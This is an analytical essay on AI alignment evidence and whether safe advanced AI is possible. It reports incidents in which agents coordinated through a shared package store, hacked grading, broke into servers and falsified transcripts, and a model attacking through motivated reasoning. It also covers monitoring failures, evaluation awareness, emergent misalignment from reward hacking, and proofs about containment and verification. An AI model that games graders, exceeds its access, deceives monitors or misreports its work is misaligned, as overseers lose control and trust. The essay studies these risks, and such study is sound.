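Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the agents' records. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. By mistake, some of the tasks were unsolvable. While looking for a way to cheat, agents found they could leave messages for one another through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

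Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as solutions. But they believed the automated grader would also read the record of their work and reject a code obtained improperly, so they set out to deceive it. Some found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and the group broke into the company's servers mainly to learn how the grader worked. Around 700 agents took part. Their reasoning shows that they considered the attack unethical but joined because it would help the group cheat.

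No earlier model could have managed reward hacking on this scale, and agents working separately would probably not have got as far. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model behind the incident as an internal research prototype never intended for release. This makes the incident weaker evidence about the models the public uses, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were also on the message board.

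The attack does not look like deceptive alignment, because the agents were trying to pass their tests, not to protect a hidden goal. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise think Mythos 5 was probably motivated by completing its task, though they say this is difficult to establish. In its summer 2026 simulations of misconduct, Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it pursues motivations of its own. The July incidents fit neither description well, because nobody had asked for the attacks and the agents were pursuing goals that people had set.

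A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it is no worse aligned than its predecessor. Although Mythos Preview did very well on the test of destructive actions, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the risk of serious harm from its misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* attributes part of the increase to the model's much greater skill at autonomous research and engineering.

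In the UK AISI incident, ordinary precautions prevented the worst outcome. A person read the proposed code and rejected it, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file only in an isolated environment. UK AISI described the margin as narrow in several cases because human vigilance was the only safeguard.

### Whether people can still catch it

UK AISI noticed the July incident because of unusual network traffic. Nobody was monitoring the runs for misconduct as they happened. Anthropic's first search of its records covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. That incident happened in January 2026 and was not discovered until August.

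The transcripts of agents' actions may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their Hugging Face data showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified some parts by making one command appear while a different one ran. The falsifications were small. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the automated grader, not people, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts.

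A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the UK AISI incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, the software running a model periodically replaces the history of the model's work with a summary. The researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the developer was a real person and the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses, or asked it directly about the situation.

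After about four additions of evidence that someone would get hurt, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack had far more effect than the evidence, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Three of them, GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had rates of 1% or less across the 100 scenarios. Resuming an attack already under way is evidently a much harder test than starting from a list of failed attempts. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their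 answers and their conduct.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the developer was simulated. In one case it inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the repository contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue, and called this pattern "motivated reasoning". Anthropic found a similar bias, along with recklessness, in its own four incidents, and considered both more serious than what it had described in earlier system cards. Such reasoning makes monitoring harder because a monitor that reads it finds an apparently innocent explanation. For that reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of these four incidents.

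Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from tests in general. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. If a model would attack in 10% of real situations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and never attacks when it recognises one, testers would measure an attack rate of 1%.

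The two analyses published in October 2026 differ on this point. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in its newer models, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they knew they were being tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and others (2026) that supports UK AISI's concern. Models trained further on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can raise a model's safety score without making it safer.

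Awareness can also distort results in the opposite direction, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the rest. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Souly and colleagues still find the behaviour concerning, since the attacks broke the exercise's instructions whether or not anyone could get hurt. They also note that Astra sometimes reasoned that it should treat the effects as real.

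### How misalignment spreads during training

It is rarely clear from an incident why a model misbehaved. Experiments that deliberately train a model badly give better evidence of the cause. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet on a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

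The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would harm a user without warning. Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the leading systems, so it does not require great capability.

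In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same thing could happen without anyone intending it. They trained a model on text describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including reasoning about harmful goals and co-operating with imaginary attackers. When asked to work on code for detecting the cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

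After ordinary safety training with chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, much as Mythos 5 gave good answers to questions while attacking in practice. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting all worked better. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, reduced the other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated as much as before. Apparently, cheating leads to other misconduct mainly when the model has learned to treat it as wrongdoing.

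These experiments are good evidence that a flawed reward can cause broad misalignment, as expected from the argument about proxies. They are also evidence that safety work can prevent much of it with fairly little effort, as long as developers know which flaw to look for.

### What the record cannot isolate

No leading developer has tested the claim directly, which would mean making AI more capable without matching safety work. Each new model uses more computing power, but its safety training, instructions and monitoring also change. Incidents lead to further safety work. After the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and UK AISI tightened its control of internet access and began to introduce live monitoring. If Opus 5.5 is better aligned than Mythos 5, then a more recent model can be better aligned, but we still don't know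 what effect greater capability would have had by itself.

A cleaner comparison would hold the training goal fixed and change only the model's capability. Two of the studies discussed in the previous section did roughly this with small systems, and their results differed. Greater capability made some agents suddenly worse in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, but made little difference in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Neither study involved agents that could recognise a test or deliberately deceive a grader.

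The finding about practical obstacles is probably the closest example among current models. If a weaker model refrains from an attack only because it cannot open an account, a stronger model with the same dispositions will attack more often. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why attacks rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. This is an inference from the models' written reasoning, and the models in each pair also differ in their training.

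### Two readings of the same record

Two alignment researchers at Anthropic draw different lessons from all this. Evan Hubinger, whose theory of deceptive alignment came up earlier, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are fairly well aligned, but that this is weak evidence about future ones. People can still check most of what today's models produce, so developers have not yet faced the harder problem of aligning models whose work people can't check. One of his main worries is that reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, could favour systems that seek resources and influence, because of instrumental convergence.

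Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026) makes the more hopeful case. He points to falling rates of misaligned behaviour in automated audits of recent models while developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He also sets a nearer target than aligning a superintelligence directly, which is to build a model capable and trustworthy enough to take over alignment research and help align its successors.

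Hubinger and Leike largely agree about the models of 2025 but disagree about how far the trend can be extrapolated, and the incidents of July 2026 lend some support to each view. Mythos 5 misbehaved on long, difficult tasks of the sort that worry Hubinger, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its alignment training carried over less well to such tasks than to direct questions. But the attack rate fell from 60% to nearly zero in the Anthropic models that followed, which is the kind of correction Leike expects. The correction is real only if those models also behave well when they do not suspect a test, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still attacked frequently in the replay of the original incident.

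## Is a safe advanced AI physically possible?

Hubinger and Leike disagree about how hard alignment is, but both assume a solution exists. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has shown that one does. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is not in a known class of unsolvable problems before they commit resources to it, but he found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control a highly capable AI.

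A long record of failure would not prove that safe advanced AI is impossible. People tried for centuries to build flying machines and perpetual motion machines, and for most of that time both projects looked hopeless. Only perpetual motion turned out to be impossible, because it conflicts with the conservation of energy. To show that safe advanced AI is also impossible, someone would have to identify a physical law that it violates.

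### The claim that nothing forbids it

Leahy told The Great Simplification in 2025 that no fundamental physical barrier prevents a safe advanced AI. He thinks it could be achieved through decades or generations of work resembling the Manhattan Project, with unlimited funding, the highest security standards and international oversight. His company works on technical alignment, but he has become much more pessimistic about that approach, which he called possible but "extremely expensive and slow".

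Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2022 with a thought experiment. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work reliably, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea is max(x, 0), a function used in neural networks. For decades researchers used sigmoids instead, which are S-shaped functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. Max(x, 0) is far simpler and works much better, and earlier researchers could have used it at once if someone had told them about it. Yudkowsky worries that developers will have to build the first dangerous system without such a textbook.

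In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that lack of knowledge is the only thing that can stop people from achieving what the laws of nature permit. He reasons that if some permitted change could never happen, whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature. There would have to be a law behind that regularity, so the change would not be permitted after all.

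None of this shows that a safe design exists. Leahy gives no argument for his judgement. Yudkowsky's textbook would contain a solution only if one exists. Deutsch's principle covers only what the laws of nature permit, and whether they permit a safe advanced AI is the point in dispute. Nor can any knowledge overcome a logical contradiction. No known law forbids a safe advanced AI, but that is much weaker than having a design. Newton's laws permitted a journey to the Moon in 1700, for example, but nobody then could have built the rocket.

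### Whether safe minds can exist

The orthogonality thesis supports the possibility of safe advanced AI, although people usually cite it as a reason for worry. If capability does not fix goals, some possible systems would be both highly capable and good for people. But the thesis does not provide a way to find such a system, or establish whether people can state a good goal precisely enough for a machine to have it.

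Human beings are better evidence that a safe AI is possible, because they already exist, much as birds did before people built aircraft. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that calling a friendly AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible mind, including human ones. Some humans "are nice and wish they were nicer", which is enough to refute the claim.

On The Great Simplification, Leahy dismisses the theory that enough intelligence makes a being peaceful. In his view, evolution gave most people a separate disposition to be nice to those around them, and sociopaths lack some of the emotions behind it. If he is right, a generally intelligent being can be kind, but its intelligence does not make it so, and engineers would have to build kindness into an AI.

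Human kindness is also unreliable. Leahy said he would not trust any person, group or even ethical principle with full power over the world. People mostly deal with others of about their own strength, who can resist or retaliate, so their good behaviour is little evidence of how they would treat someone helpless against them. The human example is therefore fairly good evidence that an advanced AI at about human level could care about people, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence could. It is no evidence that either could be controlled, because kind people do not always obey.

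### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. In outline, the premises that Koçak and colleagues extracted from his interview with Lex Fridman are:

1. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever made to have no bugs, and to stay that way for a century or more.
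2. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. (Yampolskiy left this premise unstated.)
3. AI systems will keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter malicious people.
4. Mathematical checking can approach certainty but never reach it, especially when a system can rewrite itself and store parts of its code elsewhere.
5. Nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

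The comparison with perpetual motion is the weakest part of Yampolskiy's argument. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it contradicts a law they have confirmed in many other ways, not because inventors keep failing. Yampolskiy has no comparable law that rules out safe AI. Premise 2 generalises from the history of software, and it shows that the task is very hard.

Premise 1 is also stricter than safety requires. Software can contain thousands of bugs without any of them causing a catastrophe, and engineers add independent safeguards so that one fault does not become a disaster. Premise 5 is a good reason to hold those safeguards to a much higher standard than ordinary software. But it does not make failure certain when the risk is small, and a falling yearly risk can keep the total risk small over all future time.

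Yampolskiy deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control some AI, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses. His conclusion therefore leaves open how capable a system can become before people lose control of it. However, he expects people will eventually have to face the hardest case.

### Predicting a more intelligent system

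*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict its decisions this way.

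The proof rules out predicting every decision, but some decisions may still be predictable. A beginner can predict a chess champion's next move if there is only one legal move. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

People can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. The developers of Deep Blue, which played chess, and AlphaZero, which learned Go, did not know which moves their systems would make, but they expected the systems to try to win, and both did win. As a player improves, an observer becomes less sure about its moves but more sure about the result. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes follow predictable rules on a larger scale even though nobody can predict their details without simulating every step. Known science also rules out some outcomes. For example,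 no chemist, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this reply assumes too much, because everyone knew AlphaZero's goal. Safety requires knowing whether a system's behaviour will tend towards acceptable outcomes, and we can infer that from the system's goals only if we already know them. Their example is a robot that is trained to find a red square in a maze but learns to prefer red ground, and starts painting once it gets red paint. If a system's "goals" are just the results it tends to bring about, using them to predict those results is circular.

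For the same reasons as the experiments on goal misgeneralisation, this is a serious objection to relying on present training methods, but not to the possibility of a safe system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that if a goal were built directly into a machine, knowing that goal would solve the prediction problem. They consider such machines a technological fantasy, which is a claim about what engineers can do.

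They also argue more generally that no simple procedure can predict whether an intelligent system will act safely. An intelligent system cannot be certain how its own deliberation will end until it has deliberated. If such a procedure existed, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the answer in advance, which would be a contradiction.

The first premise is doubtful for the kind of prediction that matters. A host who is still deciding what to cook cannot say what the menu will be, but can be practically certain of not deciding to poison the guests, because some values rule out certain decisions before deliberation begins. The argument also concerns certainty, while a claim that risk is acceptably low needs only a reliable estimate.

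### Controlling a more intelligent system

A simpler argument is that the less intelligent cannot control the more intelligent. Leahy expects that if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, it would win. MIRI researchers call a system strongly uncontainable if it can succeed in ways that people would not recognise in advance as workable. Yampolskiy illustrates this by repeating the observation that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were the same kind of human being. People understand human psychology especially poorly, so a system might well find unexpected ways to manipulate its guards.

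These are strong reasons not to rely on confining a hostile superintelligence. Yampolskiy distinguishes capability control, such as isolating a system or adding an off switch, from motivational control, designing the system not to want to cause harm. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary.

But Leahy's question and the idea of uncontainability both rest on the assumption that a superintelligence would resist human control. One that wanted people to be able to correct it might know many ways to disable its off switch and have no reason to use them. Its greater intelligence would then help people, because it could warn them about flaws in the switch. Leahy allows for a similar exception, a kind and wise system that wants to help, but adds that nobody knows how to make one. The main problem is then how to build a system that does not resist control.

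Another answer, which Koçak and colleagues extracted from an interview with LeCun, is that an AI system trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as intelligent and will work like a spam filter. People would then not have to match the attacker themselves, but they would have to be able to trust the assistant, so this answer also needs at least one capable system that is on their side.

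### Machinery that evolves away from human needs

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even a well-intentioned AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. They define general AI as machinery that learns and can maintain and replace all its own parts without people. Because hardware wears out and software changes, such a system is a changing population of components. Some components will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or spread, and those will become more common. This is natural selection, and it doesn't require any part of the system to intend it. Landry and Ellen call the result "substrate-needs convergence" because the components come to shape the world around the needs of the material they are made of.

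Those needs differ from ours. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, and electronics run well in cold that would kill a person. Selection would therefore push conditions on Earth beyond what humans can survive. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen rejects the objection that an aligned superintelligence would detect the drift and stop it, arguing that this assumes more control than any system can have. To correct its side effects, an AI has to detect them, model them, simulate where they lead, compare the result with its goals, and intervene. It can do each of these only in part, and the errors multiply. Correction also removes the harmful variants that the system can detect, leaving the undetectable ones to spread.

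The argument identifies a danger that aligning an AI's goals would not remove by itself, but it does not prove that harm is inevitable. Selection requires variants that copy themselves and pass on their differences. Living things do this constantly, whereas factories make chips from a checked design, and computers can detect and repair nearly all copying errors. Control also does not require tracking every effect. A thermostat keeps a room at a habitable temperature without modelling every air molecule. Ellen would say that people depend on countless conditions besides temperature, which is true, so the outcome depends on how fast harmful variants arise compared with how fast the system finds and removes them. Nobody has measured or derived either rate.

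The definition also limits the conclusion to machinery that needs no human help to survive. An advanced AI could match skilled people at intellectual work and still depend on them to run power stations, mines and factories. If Landry and Ellen are right, people have a strong reason never to hand over that work.

### Separate services instead of one agent

The arguments that advanced AI can't be controlled mostly concern a single agent with broad goals and the freedom to pursue them. Some researchers think people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building such an agent.

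*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a large collection of AI services that each perform a limited task. His example is translation. An excellent translator needs to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but it uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then the task is over. Such a system could know more than any person without having plans for the future.

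One of the services would be developing new services. AI systems would interpret what a client wants, propose a design, build and test it, and then monitor and upgrade the product. The technology as a whole could improve itself very quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Developers could test each finished product thoroughly because it would not keep changing. Drexler concluded that general-purpose agents would offer little that services could not.

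AI companies have not followed his advice. LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs, says the leading companies increasingly focus on general agents that plan and act across almost every kind of task. An agent saves its user the work of dividing a project into parts, choosing a service for each and checking how they fit together. With services, people would have to do more of that work themselves or build a coordinating system that starts to resemble an agent.

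Drexler acknowledges that services would reduce the problem of controlling general agents but not solve it. Services could also help people build dangerous agents, and he wanted more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among services. The Hugging Face attack shows why, since it began when agents meant to work alone found a way to communicate. Those agents were not the narrow services Drexler had in mind, but his proposal relies on restricting the information and resources that pass between components. The incident suggests that these restrictions have to hold against systems that try to get around them.

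### A predictor that wants nothing

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes a different way to separate intelligence from agency. He launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Its design, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and it plans to increase intelligence while restricting the other two.

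*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safe advanced AI could work. Today's models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it. The proposed AI, called the Predictor, would instead learn from data that separates facts from claims. For example, if a company says its product is safe, the data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe (*AI Safety*, 2026).

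The second requirement is that training never favour a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset. It can predict that an announcement would cause a panic, but training never rewards it for causing or preventing one. Bengio and colleagues argue that without such rewards, it has no incentive to learn to manipulate people.

A separate program decides whether to release an answer, and asks the Predictor how the release would affect the chance of some specified harm, H. The program withholds the answer if

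logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α.

Q is the Predictor's probability estimate, logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α is a threshold that people choose. If α is 0.69, the program blocks any answer that would at least double the odds of the harm, for instance from one in a million to two in a million.

The remaining danger is that training happens to produce a Predictor that systematically understates harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most

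C × R.

Possible Predictors are grouped by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, and its usefulness depends on whether C and R are small. Nobody has yet measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false assurances that fit together, and few of the possible patterns of error would produce them. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. The first argument is open to doubt because a single internal rule, such as "understate the danger of plans of this kind", could produce thousands of matching errors, and networks often learn simple rules.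 Bengio and colleagues reply that such a rule would still make the Predictor less accurate, which training penalises.

They acknowledge other gaps. They specify what separating facts from claims must achieve but provide no complete algorithm for it. They assume that the combined risk from a perfectly honest Predictor's many approved answers would be acceptable. Their proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions and lists agentic versions as current research. Scientist AI is therefore a detailed research programme with a conditional safety argument, not yet a working alternative to the leading models.

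LawZero maintains that this design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, since honesty serves both. But the design does limit the Predictor's usefulness, because it answers questions and does not carry out projects. It also rules out using reinforcement learning to reward the Predictor for results in the world, which is a common way to train agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts to make AI safe by design depart significantly from the standard methods for building the leading models, so their developers would have to catch up using other methods. Withholding an answer can also be unsafe, since a doctor in an emergency may be better off with a risky answer than with none.

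LawZero's main answer to the demand for agents is to use the Predictor as a guardrail for them. An agent might propose a software patch, and the Predictor would estimate the patch's consequences before anyone installed it. *AI Safety* treats this as one layer of protection among several. The guardrail would let people keep much of an agent's usefulness, but only as long as the Predictor can detect the harm in plans from an agent that may be more capable than the Predictor itself.

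## Can the safety of an advanced AI be proved or tested in advance?

Before developers release a new system, they need to know how it will behave in situations that have not yet arisen. A proof could cover every situation, while tests can only sample them. Theorems from computer science limit what anyone can prove about a system, and statistics limits what anyone can learn from testing it. Neither limit shows that a safe advanced AI is impossible.

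### A checker for every program

The best-known limit comes from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable. If an always-correct checker existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program and run the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. It would then run forever if the checker's result was "stops", and stop if the result was "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's result for it is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

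Turing ruled out a single method for telling whether any given program will stop, but people can still tell for many particular programs. Rice's theorem (1953) extends his result to any yes-or-no question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. "Will this program ever harm anyone?" is such a question, if someone can define harm precisely.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove the case of harm directly:

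1. Suppose a checker called Harm could always tell whether a program R, given an input D, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. HaltHarm is therefore harmful only if T stops.
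4. By asking Harm about HaltHarm, anyone could find out whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence. They assume that it could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. Under their strict definition of containment, a guard must stop the system whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

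The second half of that definition matters because the theorem does not rule out a guard that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless. Such a guard would never let a harmful program through, and its only mistakes would be blocking harmless ones. How much usefulness people would lose depends on how many useful programs come with a proof that the guard can check. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though not zero. They add that people use phone apps even though nobody has proved that opening one won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

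One of their illustrations, the busy beaver problem, has since been partly solved. A busy beaver is a program of a given size, for a very simple kind of computer, that does as much as possible before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the answer was unknown even for programs with five internal states, because researchers had been unable to analyse about 40 of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case by establishing whether each of 181,385,789 programs stops. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps, and a computer has checked the whole proof. The six-state case is far harder, since one program found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping. Some cases of an undecidable problem can therefore be solved, but the difficulty can rise very steeply from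 one case to the next.

### How long it takes to check a real network

Turing's proof concerns computers with unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that today's language models take in a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. Someone could in principle check such a model by trying every possible input, but this would take far too long. An input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of plain text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

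Better methods check many inputs at once. Many networks consist of units that compute max(x, 0), so each unit is either off (it outputs 0) or on (it passes its input along). For any fixed pattern of "off" and "on", the network is a linear function that a computer can check quickly. But the number of patterns can also grow exponentially. Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as in any other problem with quickly checkable solutions. Here, a solution is an input that makes the network break a rule, and finding one may require a huge search. Proving that no such input exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

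Großmann collects several results of this kind. In the table below, PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and EXPSPACE is the class it can solve with an exponentially growing amount.

| What someone wants to check | Difficulty in the worst case | Effect of the October 2026 refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple properties of networks of max(x, 0) units | NP-complete | Removes the usual argument for exponential time |
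| Whether an AI's behaviour meets a strict safety requirement | coNP-complete | Removes the usual argument for exponential time |
| Whether a system obeys rules about the order of events | PSPACE-complete | No direct effect |
| Simple properties of an idealised Transformer | EXPSPACE-complete | None, since exponential time is provably necessary |
| What an arbitrary program will do | Undecidable | None, since no amount of time is enough |

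The refutation in the last column concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A problem can be NP-complete without requiring exponential time, so people who claimed that checking must take exponential time needed an extra assumption. They usually assumed this hypothesis, which is that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation by its AI, and Anthropic published an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n.

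This does not make checking easy. If the exponent were √n, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would need 2^100 steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer performing a billion billion steps a second. The P versus NP question, whether NP-complete problems have a truly fast solution, remains open. But some claims are now weaker, such as the inference in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), from a coNP-completeness result, that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. Checking could still take that long, but we no longer have the standard reason for thinking that it must.

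Großmann acknowledges that all these results concern worst cases, so a particular network may be easy to check. He considers worst cases the right standard for a general guarantee, which must also hold in rare and difficult situations.

### What a checker has to give up

Agarwal argues that an alignment checker can have any two of the three properties people want from it, but not all three. These properties are soundness (it never approves a misaligned system), completeness (it never rejects an aligned one), and tractability (its running time stays manageable as systems grow).

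Part of the argument rests on a very simple system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if it answers "yes" to at least 95% of possible inputs, which requires a threshold of 0.05 or lower. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but their answers differ only on inputs between those two numbers. If no test falls in that gap, a checker cannot tell the systems apart and has to approve both or reject both. Some gap will remain however many tests the checker runs.

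This part of the argument, including Agarwal's claim that the barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, holds only for checkers that cannot look inside the system. Someone who can read the threshold doesn't need any tests. AI developers can read every number in their own networks, but they still have to work out what the numbers do together. The NP-completeness results apply to that problem.

The three possible compromises do describe current practice well:

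- Checkers that give up speed are sound and complete, but they only work on small systems, such as embedded controllers.
- Checkers that give up completeness calculate guaranteed limits on a network's output over a restricted range of inputs, and give no verdict where the limits are too loose.
- Methods that give up soundness include benchmarks, human ratings and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in this group.

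Agarwal tried the second compromise on a network with only 32 hidden units, trained to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The checker could guarantee this for 49% of the square, but not for 64% or more. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may not have held everywhere, and the checker used a fairly crude method. The result still suggests that such guarantees are far from covering language models with many billions of adjustable numbers.

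### Choosing what to build

A general checker must work on any system, but engineers can choose a design they are able to check. For example, programmers can prove that a particular sorting program always puts its list in order, even though no general method can predict what every program will do.

They have also proved much more complicated software correct. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites the HACMS programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its formally verified components included seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The drawback is that the labour needed to prove software correct has grown steeply with the software's size.

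Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI the same way, starting from components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They start with halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always stops, and so does a chain of such networks.

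Once a system is certain to stop, a second program, the judge, can check its output before anyone sees it. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless, pre-approved reply instead. The combined system then never produces an output that the judge would reject, even though nobody has analysed the network. This guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main practical difficulty.

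Agents create another problem, because an agent runs a model over and over, feeding each result into the next step. Each step may stop while the agent as a whole goes on forever, and a judge that sees one step at a time may approve every part of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps. They also suggest rewarding the agent with

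U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R is the value of reaching state s and C is a cost that keeps rising with time t until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter is the safer choice. The formula works only if the agent actually pursues U, and a system can learn a different goal from the one its developers reward.

Guaranteed halting also doesn't make a program safe, since the program can send one disastrous command before it stops. Melo and colleagues accept this, but they claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, so that people can at least investigate it. That investigation may still take far too long.

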